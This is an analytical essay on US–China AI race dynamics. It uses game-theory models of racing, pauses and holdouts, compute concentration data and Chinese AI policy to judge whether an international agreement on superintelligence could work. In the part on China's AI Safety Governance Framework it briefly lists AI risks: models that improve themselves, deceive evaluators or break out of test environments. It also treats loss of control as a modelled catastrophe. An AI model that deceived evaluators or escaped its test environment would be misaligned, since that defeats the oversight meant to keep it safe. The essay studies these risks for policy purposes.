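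Ash also worried that the loser of the race would be completely at the winner's mercy. The size of that loss doesn't appear in the formula because a country deciding whether to break a joint pause compares the pause with building alone, and it doesn't lose the race in either case. Fear of defeat therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it matters a great deal to a country that isn't sure its rival is pausing.

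### Racing against a racer

If the rival is certain to race, a country in the RAND example does better by racing too. With the higher shared cost, it gets 3 if it races and 1.4 if it stays cautious. With the lower cost, it gets 5 if it races and 3.4 if it stays cautious. The gap is 1.6 in both cases and would be the same whatever the shared cost, because one racer is enough to impose the whole cost on both countries. Caution therefore reduces the country's chance of winning without making it any safer.

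The post's model has the same feature. If one country builds, the other has an even chance of winning the prize by building too, but is sure to lose it by pausing. The risk of disaster is q either way, so building is better unless disaster is certain.

So both models weaken the futility argument against mutual restraint, but they support the argument against unilateral restraint and justify Vance's worry about pausing while China continues.

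Tan (2025) takes this logic furthest in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If the AGI is misaligned, the first country to deploy it and the country that comes second suffer the same disaster with the same probability. The disaster therefore cancels out when a country compares the two positions, so its size does not affect the decision to go first. A worse disaster only means that more of the racing takes place at an expected loss. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which countries deploy despite expecting a loss.

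Tan's result seems to conflict with the RAND result because the two models compare different things. In Tan's model, the alternative to going first is that the rival goes first, and the possibility that neither goes is left out. Tan explicitly describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default, whereas Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before the race begins. If Tan's description fits the present, an agreement first has to change what each side expects of the other, and fear of disaster alone won't do that.

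Tan adds that a government may also want to build AGI first because it thinks its own would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes that it has an 80% chance of building AGI safely, that the rival has a 70% chance, and that disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good. Going first then lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.9 times as much as winning, on top of the value of winning itself. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the government that fears AI most may have the strongest reason to race, provided it trusts itself more than its rival and expects the rival to build AGI anyway. Both rivals can believe that they are the safer one, though at most one of them is right.

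In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use argument rather than a formula to conclude that the AI race is a stag hunt. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then revise these numbers in three steps.

First, they lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1. They argue that racing increases several separate risks, including AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and nuclear instability. It also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and makes that research less useful, since discovering that a system is dangerous helps little if the pressure to race keeps you from stopping.

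Second, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, and a slight lead may not confer much military power. A rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors, could produce a larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

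Third, they raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation could also bring benefits such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war.

After the second step, racing alone and joint restraint are tied at 3, and racing is still better against a racer, so a country loses nothing by racing and might gain. Only the last step, which adds the benefits of cooperation, breaks the tie, and a critic who doubts that China and the United States would cooperate on much can reject it. This objection applies even if readers pay attention to the order of the numbers and not to their size, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they should, because the last step changes the order.

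Even in their final version, a country whose rival races gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it holds back. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. A country that races can also persuade its rival that it has to race too, so believing in a race may help cause one.

This reply has some force, because in a stag hunt a country can sensibly choose caution without being certain that its rival will. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, caution gains 1.4 if the rival is cautious and loses 1.6 if the rival races, so it is the better bet if the chance that the rival is cautious exceeds about 53%. The general threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B) divided by the shared cost, c. In this example, it would rise to 80% with a shared cost of 2 and fall to 10% with a shared cost of 16.

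In the post's model, if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good and has a 20% chance of happening, a country should pause when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing the race is also three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to about 62%. Ash's worry about defeat therefore doesn't change which game the countries are playing, but verification has to give them more confidence that their rival will pause.

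### When a pause can pay against a racer

The result that one should always race against a racer depends on the assumption that a single racer creates all of the danger, no matter who wins. The oldest well-known model of an AI race, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013, published in AI & Society in 2016), did not assume this. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes enmity as a scale from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where a rival's safe victory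 is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity could both increase the danger, especially if taking risks mattered more to winning than skill did. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger rose when the teams knew more about each other. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later qualified this, finding that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart but may cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are close. This matters for treaties because inspectors who confirm that a rival is complying may also reveal how close behind it is.

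On Armstrong and colleagues' scale a disaster is never worse than losing to one's worst enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. Four variables determine what the states do:

- the capability gap between them
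- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured in units of a safe win, so that a cost of 5 means a disaster five times as bad as winning is good
- technological uncertainty, which makes the winner harder to predict and a burst of speed less valuable

In this model, a state that pauses takes every precaution and moves more slowly, but it may still win, in which case its superintelligence is safe. Pausing against a racer therefore lowers both the chance of disaster and the state's own chance of victory, which is worthwhile if disaster is bad enough.

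At parity it has to be very bad. Take a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on Roussel and colleagues' scale). If both states race, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 15%. A state that pauses alone cuts that risk only to about 12%, and its own chance of winning falls to 18%. The formulas in their appendix give these thresholds for two evenly matched states:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Cost above which a joint pause is stable | Cost above which pausing against a racer pays |
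|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". If the states are evenly matched and the cost is below the first threshold, they are in Preemption, where both race. Between the two thresholds they are in Trust, which is a stag hunt. Above the second they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead, and in it the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

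Subversion is probably the most relevant to the United States, if it has a substantial lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten when both sides choose the same policy, again with winner-takes-all stakes and low uncertainty. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins about two times in three, and the risk of disaster falls from 15% to 5%. Pausing is worthwhile for the frontrunner once a disaster is about as bad as a safe win is good. But the laggard keeps racing against a pausing frontrunner until a disaster is about 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. So a frontrunner with a large enough lead can have selfish reasons to slow down alone, even though its rival will take advantage. Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead is based on a similar idea.

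There is some experimental support for the idea that whoever is losing a race is most tempted to cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. They tended to respond to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Governments may behave differently from people in an experiment.

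The 15% figure deserves some caution. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which the median estimate for human extinction was often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad. In the equations, the figure determines both how much speed a racer gains and how much risk it takes. If it were 5%, the first threshold for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, but the second would fall from 8.9 to 5.2, because a racer that takes less risk also gains less speed.

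Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order, both from 2023. This evidence is weaker than the model, because Trump revoked the order in 2025 and opinion polls don't measure what a government would give up to avoid a risk. The researchers concede in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper, that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

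### A prize that can be won only once

The games so far are played once, but governments deal with each other for decades. A standard result for repeated games is that two players in a prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future and don't know when the game will end, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. If they know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both cheat then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

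AGI weakens this mechanism because it may end the game. A country that cheats and wins in the same round never faces its punishment. Abraham and colleagues built this into a second version of their model. In each round, there is a fixed chance that one of the two countries develops AGI. If neither does, they collect an interim return from ordinary AI and play again. In one strategy in the model, called a grim trigger, both countries are cautious until one races, after which both race until one wins.

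In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the temptation was 1.6 and the shared loss was 1. Ignoring interim returns, a cheater gains the 1.6 only if AGI arrives in the round in which it cheats, before the rival can respond. It expects to lose 1 either way, because after that round both countries race until the end. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds is greater than 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5%. If the shared loss were 0.2, a chance above 12.5% would be enough.

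So repetition helps less than in the textbook case, but it can still sustain an agreement that would fail in a single round. How much it helps depends on the length of a round, meaning the time a rival needs to notice the cheating and start racing too. AGI is unlikely to arrive before the rival responds if that takes a month, but if it takes three years, the threat of a response may not deter cheating. Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is too easy implies a high chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds.

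The model is somewhat optimistic in two ways. In the model, racing changes who is likely to win but doesn't bring AGI any sooner, whereas a real breakout would be an attempt to reach AGI before anyone could react. Also, interim returns help an agreement only if caution earns at least as much as racing. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when it does, but a company that releases better models sooner will usually earn more from them.

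In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. They find that the firms can race forever if the risk of a common disaster is low but not if it is high, and that slowing down together is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. Their results match the simpler models on the importance of the risk and the critics of treaties on the importance of secrecy.

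### Whose estimate of the risk?

Researchers choose the payoffs in these models rather than measure them, and the size of the disaster they assume determines whether the result is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The models are useful because they show that the important disagreement is about how large the shared danger is compared with the advantage of winning. Someone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is assuming, knowingly or not, that the danger is comparatively small.

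Some people hold that view, and for them the futility argument against a treaty is much stronger. If you think loss of control is very unlikely and the other dangers of racing are modest, then the temptation exceeds the shared cost, and both sides will cheat unless something stops them. Someone who sees no danger at all in racing doesn't face a dilemma, because when the shared cost in the RAND model is zero, joint racing is exactly as good as joint caution and a treaty would benefit neither side.

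Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the formal case for a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that in a geopolitical contest a state values its capability relative to its rival's, so its payoff is its own capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. If alignment work slows a state down, any state that does more of it falls behind. Each state therefore does the bare minimum, which is less than would be best for the world. They leave disaster out of the payoff because they see the danger of being dominated as immediate and the danger from misaligned AI as lying in the future.

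This assumption may well describe how governments behave. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead suggests that he sees the payoffs this way. But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose racing gives a state a capability of 2 and caution gives it 1. If each state's payoff is its own capability minus half its rival's, joint racing yields 1 and joint caution 0.5, so both states prefer to race and there is no dilemma for a treaty to solve. If each subtracts double its rival's capability instead, joint caution is better than joint racing and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In either case, joint caution becomes stable if the payoffs include a large enough shared harm from racing, as they do in the RAND model. Catalini and colleagues have shown what happens if governments ignore the danger, but not whether governments would keep ignoring it as evidence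 accumulated.

The researcher Katja Grace made the opposite case in TIME in 2023, comparing AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may drown everybody, including themselves, so the best individual choice could be to walk. Yet Grace also described a person who sprints anyway, reasoning that someone else might sprint and would be less careful, and this person is acting on Tan's saviour premium.

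A stag hunt also requires both governments to be worried. They may judge the danger differently, and if one is sceptical, both will race. Suppose that in the RAND example one government puts the shared harm at 3 and the other at 1. The second prefers to race whatever the first does. The first would be happy with joint caution, but since it knows the second will race, it does better to race too.

The sceptical government could as easily be America's as China's, given Trump's opposition to a slowdown, although people who use the futility argument in Washington tend to assume it would be China's. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a 2026 speech, but the August post that reports this is unsure how to interpret it. Even two worried governments could end up racing if each thought the other's expressions of concern were a trick to slow it down.

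## Does one holdout make an agreement worthless?

In a game with two players, a single refusal prevents an agreement, but in a group of ten states, seven can sign while three stay out. The agreement is worthwhile for the seven if it still leaves them better off than having no agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) that it can.

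Schelling began with hockey players who went without helmets, partly because many of them thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Schelling generalised this into a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but benefits when others cooperate. In this model, k is the smallest number of players who can gain by cooperating when nobody else does.

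Suppose that joining an agreement costs a state 3, and that each member's restraint gives every one of the ten states 1, including the holdouts. The costs and benefits fall in roughly this way in AI safety, where a developer that slows down pays for it alone while society at large gets the benefit, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. With m members, each member gets m − 3 and each holdout gets m:

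| Members | Each member gets | Each holdout gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | – |

Three members only break even, so k is four. With seven members, the holdouts do much better than the members, who may well resent it. But if the seven gave up on the agreement because of the holdouts, they would each lose 4.

A critic can object that no state would remain a member on these terms, because a member that leaves saves 3 and loses only the 1 that its own restraint gave it. It therefore gains 2, but only if the others carry on. If one state leaves a coalition of four, the remaining three gain nothing from continuing and may give up too, which would leave the state that left with 0 instead of the 1 it had as a member. This threat is weaker in a coalition of seven, because the remaining six would still get 3 each and would lose that by disbanding.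 A larger agreement will therefore tend to shrink towards its minimum size unless something else holds it together.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation when they have to enforce the agreement themselves. The limit depends on the problem and can be anywhere from fewer than three countries to at least two hundred.

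Schelling also noticed that a coalition can grow so large that nobody else wants to join. In the example, the three states outside a coalition of seven get 7 each. If all three joined, everyone would get 10 − 3, which is also 7. So the last holdouts may stay out because they already benefit from the agreement.

### When the holdout takes from the members

In this example, a holdout benefits from what the members provide but doesn't harm them. Schelling contrasted a lighthouse with whaling. If enough shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, it is worth building no matter how many others use it for free. But whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit, so the number of whalers outside the agreement matters more than the number inside.

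To make the example more like whaling, suppose each holdout also takes 1 from every member, perhaps by gaining a military advantage over it. Six members would then lose 1 each, while seven would gain 1 each, so k rises from four to seven. If each holdout instead takes 6 from every member, nine members facing a single holdout each get 9 − 3 − 6 = 0. In that case k is ten, and the futility argument is correct because one refusal makes the agreement pointless.

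A winner-takes-all race for superintelligence would be like this last case, except that only states able to win the race would count. But the winner might not gain much. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that a hasty winner still risks losing control, that several developers could reach advanced AI at about the same time, and that espionage or independent discovery could prevent any of them from keeping it to themselves. If several developers had the technology, a holdout could take less from the members, which would lower k, but more developers could cause an accident.

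### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In Schelling's example, the members' contributions add up. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) describes two other ways contributions can combine. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the result, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people try for a prize and everyone benefits if any of them succeeds.

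In *Why cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett used the distinction to sort international problems. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, summarises his examples. A single country could save everybody by building a system to deflect an asteroid. Eradicating polio requires every country to cooperate. Slowing climate change requires the combined effort of many countries, but it can go ahead without Monaco.

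*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same three types to AI. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) would be a best shot, because once somebody had found it, everyone could use it and no holdout could prevent that. Safety standards need broad participation, partly because developers may otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone.

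Most accidents are a matter of total effort, meaning that each state's precautions reduce the harm even if another state takes none. If a badly tested system harms patients in a holdout state, the member states' own testing still protects their patients. Very large accidents can also add up this way, so preventing one is worthwhile even if a holdout causes another. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if the world carries on as usual. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of another kind.

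Misuse of freely downloadable models is closer to a weakest-link problem. Once one developer publishes a model that can help people make biological weapons, the other developers' caution does little to keep that help from terrorists. Controls can still help, because delaying publication gives governments time to prepare defences, and fewer dangerous models may mean fewer attacks.

Military advantage works like whaling and doesn't fit any of the three types, because one state's advantage is another's disadvantage. Scott Barrett covered agreements about what states ought not to do in a separate chapter, "Mutual restraint".

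Superintelligence that escapes control is the clearest weakest-link danger, because the least careful builder can cause the disaster alone. But Hirshleifer found that people have more reason to contribute under a weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, because a person who shirks when everyone else has done their part wastes all of it and shares in the loss. He also found that they have less reason to contribute under a best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed both findings in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

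A state that fears uncontrolled superintelligence and expects every other state to hold back is in a similar position, but a stag hunt with many hunters is more fragile than one with two, because each has to trust all the others. This arrangement also gives no protection against a state that doesn't share the fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think people who worry about a rogue state are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They expect leaders who understood the danger to see far worse odds and want a treaty. But 5% was often the median estimate of extinction risk in the surveys that Roussel and colleagues drew on, so a leader could believe those odds without being ignorant.

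### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so the chance of disaster is about 41%. If an agreement makes four of them safe, only the holdout's 10% remains, so the agreement removes about three quarters of the risk.

The result is less encouraging if the risks are not independent. Developers use similar methods, which might fail for all of them or for none. In the extreme case, there is a single 10% chance that the shared method leads to disaster. Five developers are then no more dangerous than one, so an agreement that binds four of them leaves the risk at 10%. The risks are probably partly independent, since developers share many techniques but differ in how carefully they use them.

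Holdouts may also be more dangerous than members, because careful developers are probably more willing to accept limits. If four careful developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a reckless holdout has a 30% chance, the total risk is 43%. An agreement that eliminated the risk from the four careful developers would only lower the total to 30%. But a holdout with no rival close behind might feel less pressure to cut corners.

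The size of each developer's risk also matters a great deal. If five developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing disaster, the total chance is 97%, and binding four of them still leaves 50%. If any one developer is certain to cause disaster, binding the others doesn't reduce the eventual risk. The holdout version of the futility argument is therefore strongest for people who think anyone who builds superintelligence will lose control of it. Someone who thinks the risk from each developer is small, and mostly independent of the others, should expect a partial agreement to remove much of the total risk.

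Even when disaster is certain, binding the others delays it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a ban, estimate the delay in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think that a pause by the United States alone might add about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably add a couple of years.

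If the alternative is extinction, two more years of life for everyone are worth a great deal in themselves. Researchers might also use the time to make superintelligence safe. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 5% chance of succeeding in each year of delay. Two years would then give them about a 10% chance, ten years about 40%, and eighty years, the delay Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, about 98%. The holdout would have to adopt the solution too, which it presumably would if it understood the danger and the solution wasn't too expensive.

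Delay also has drawbacks. People would wait longer for medicines and other benefits that better AI might bring, and a reckless holdout might use the time to overtake more careful developers. A two-year delay is therefore worth much less to someone who expects little progress in safety research, or who thinks that disaster is unlikely anyway.

### Who could be a holdout that matters?

The example had five developers, but the real number depends largely on who has compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. Epoch AI also found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the large clusters of AI chips by May 2025.

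Frontier model training is even more concentrated. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute.

Chipmaking has a narrower bottleneck. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's Huawei designs its own AI chips, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, its output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

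A great power can therefore defeat an agreement on military advantage or superintelligence by refusing to join, and at present only the United States and China could do so. People who make the futility argument usually mean China, but on these figures the United States would be the larger holdout, and Trump has already rejected a slowdown.

A small state could break the rules of a strict agreement fairly easily, but reaching the frontier would be much harder. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand of them would reach the limit in a month. The world has the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI, so many states could get hold of a thousand. With today's methods, however, the resulting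 model would be well behind the best ones.

Wealthy states that could choose to build large data centres fall between these extremes. The European Union has detailed rules for AI but is far behind the United States and China in compute and frontier models, as The Brussels Times notes. Its refusal to join would do little immediate harm. It could matter more if the two leaders stopped advancing, because others could then catch up more easily.

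Governments can regulate companies that hold out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so a single government could bind them by law.

Voluntary agreements between companies are more vulnerable to holdouts. When Amodei called for pacing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted, according to The Brussels Times. Epoch AI observes that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top frontier labs, so if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, other companies might have enough hardware to replace them. A company could escape a national law by moving abroad, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight", but it would still need chips there.

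A criminal group doesn't have the compute to train a frontier model, so it has to download one that somebody else has published or steal one. An agreement can make both harder without the group's consent, much as plutonium controls can restrict terrorists who never signed them. For this kind of misuse, the holdout that matters is a developer that publishes a dangerous model or fails to protect one from theft.

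### Falling costs and new holdouts

The list of possible holdouts will probably grow if AI abilities keep getting cheaper. For example, if the cost of a given ability fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two years. Models below the frontier are already much cheaper than the leading ones. According to The Brussels Times, DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its V4 Flash model, while OpenAI charges $5 for GPT-5.5.

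These prices are for using models rather than training them, but developers are also learning to do more with smaller models. The open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a developer adjusts during training) than xAI's Grok 4, yet achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to better selection and cleaning of the training data.

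Freely downloadable models spread these abilities to people who couldn't train a model themselves. Several of the most popular are Chinese. The Brussels Times reported in September 2026 that the American share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, had fallen from around 70% to about 30% in a year. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had gained share because they were cheap, though American companies still dominated the expensive end of the market. An agreement could stop developers from publishing more capable models, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

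The leaders are improving too. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and the five American companies' share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. So the number of developers who can match today's best model may grow quickly while the number who can build the best model at any given time stays small.

This matters more for some dangers than for others. If the danger is that a rival gains a military lead, the few developers at the frontier remain the ones to worry about. But if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, for example once it can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, more developers will reach that level every year, and a limit on the largest training runs will stop fewer and fewer of them.

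An example of Schelling's shows how a few newcomers can reduce the number of holdouts an agreement can withstand. A harbour gets clogged if more than 40 vessels use it at once. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to operate only a third of the time, 30 of their vessels are in use at once, and the 10 holdouts' vessels bring the total to 40, so the harbour stays clear. With 120 shipowners, even full participation only brings the number down to 40, so a single holdout would clog the harbour.

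Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait for an agreement, the more likely AI hardware is to spread and bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are to loosen. Their draft agreement would restrict both large training runs and research on AI algorithms. That could slow the arrival of new holdouts, but research needs far less equipment than a frontier training run and is harder to monitor.

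## What does China want from AI, and does it keep agreements?

Only the United States and China could currently defeat an agreement on superintelligence by refusing to join it. People who make the futility argument usually assume that China would refuse, or would sign and cheat. They can't expect the Chinese leadership to state its intentions candidly, so they infer them from its economic plans, its rules for its own companies and its record on earlier agreements.

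### Adoption or superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies frontier AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. When they wrote in 2025, most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably wouldn't achieve it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a state project like the Manhattan Project. The leaders mainly wanted companies to use AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports.

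The official targets fit this description. Under the AI+ Initiative, a national programme to spread AI through the economy, the State Council wants adoption of AI agents and devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, extend the initiative to all industries. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also sees adoption as Beijing's priority.

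Several Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Zhipu's founders started with the same aim. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. These ambitions make the lack of a state project less reassuring, since America's frontier models come from private companies too.

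The Chinese armed forces also want AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, says that they have sought to use it to make decisions faster than their adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

American officials think China is also taking the technology from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. China's Commerce Ministry denied that the developer Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi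 K3, and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

All this is good evidence that Chinese organisations want frontier AI, but it doesn't show why. A company that hopes to sell cheap software to factories has as much reason to copy the best model as one that hopes to build superintelligence.

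The evidence about adoption has limits too, since it doesn't show that China would slow down if America did. A government that wants AI mainly for economic growth still wants better models, and its companies might reach AGI without the leadership ever deciding to pursue it. So Graylin goes too far when, in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the idea that China wouldn't slow down "complete BS". But if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, China would lose little that it currently wants by giving up superintelligence. It would lose much more from a treaty that restricted ordinary commercial AI.

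### What China requires of its own developers

Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company may have to pass a security assessment and file details with regulators before it offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can also inspect its training data and algorithms. The American equivalent is voluntary. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

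The technology analyst Poe Zhao described gaps in the Chinese rules to The Indian Express. The rules don't give outside evaluators the continuing access to a lab during development that Amodei proposes. They also apply to companies that serve the public, and publishing a model for others to download may not count as a service. A company that kept a dangerous model for its own research would presumably escape most of the rules, although a model that helps to build its successors could do a lot of harm without being released.

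On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of AI risks includes models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, which are largely the dangers that worry Amodei. The committee also asks developers to check safety during training, but the framework is guidance, so they have no legal duty to follow it.

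Some well-connected people in China seem to take these dangers seriously. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the country's AI safety institute brings together Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and State Council adviser Xue Lan. Chinese companies have done less. The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's documents for its V4 model omitted safeguards common in American labs. It also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official, who thinks China's stated concerns are a performance meant to make the Americans look bad.

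Fedasiuk's suspicion is more plausible about the framework, which developers can ignore without penalty, than about the 2023 measures, which can delay a product. Those measures, however, deal largely with the content a model may produce for the public, including about politics. They show that Beijing can make its companies follow rules it cares about, but not that it cares as much about loss of control.

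### China's proposals to other countries

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for governing AI internationally, which Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives in full. It opens by describing AI as both a possible "international public good" and a source of unprecedented risks. The plan favours common technical standards and wider access to AI for poorer countries, but it doesn't propose a limit on training.

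Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and several others signed at the end of July (Fudan University, 2026). The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Kazakhstan joined both groups within a month.

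The new organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to RCC. None of these would limit what a member may develop, and support for open source could make some limits harder to enforce. Beijing may be reconsidering its support for open source. Chinese officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, as Bharath Reddy notes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*.

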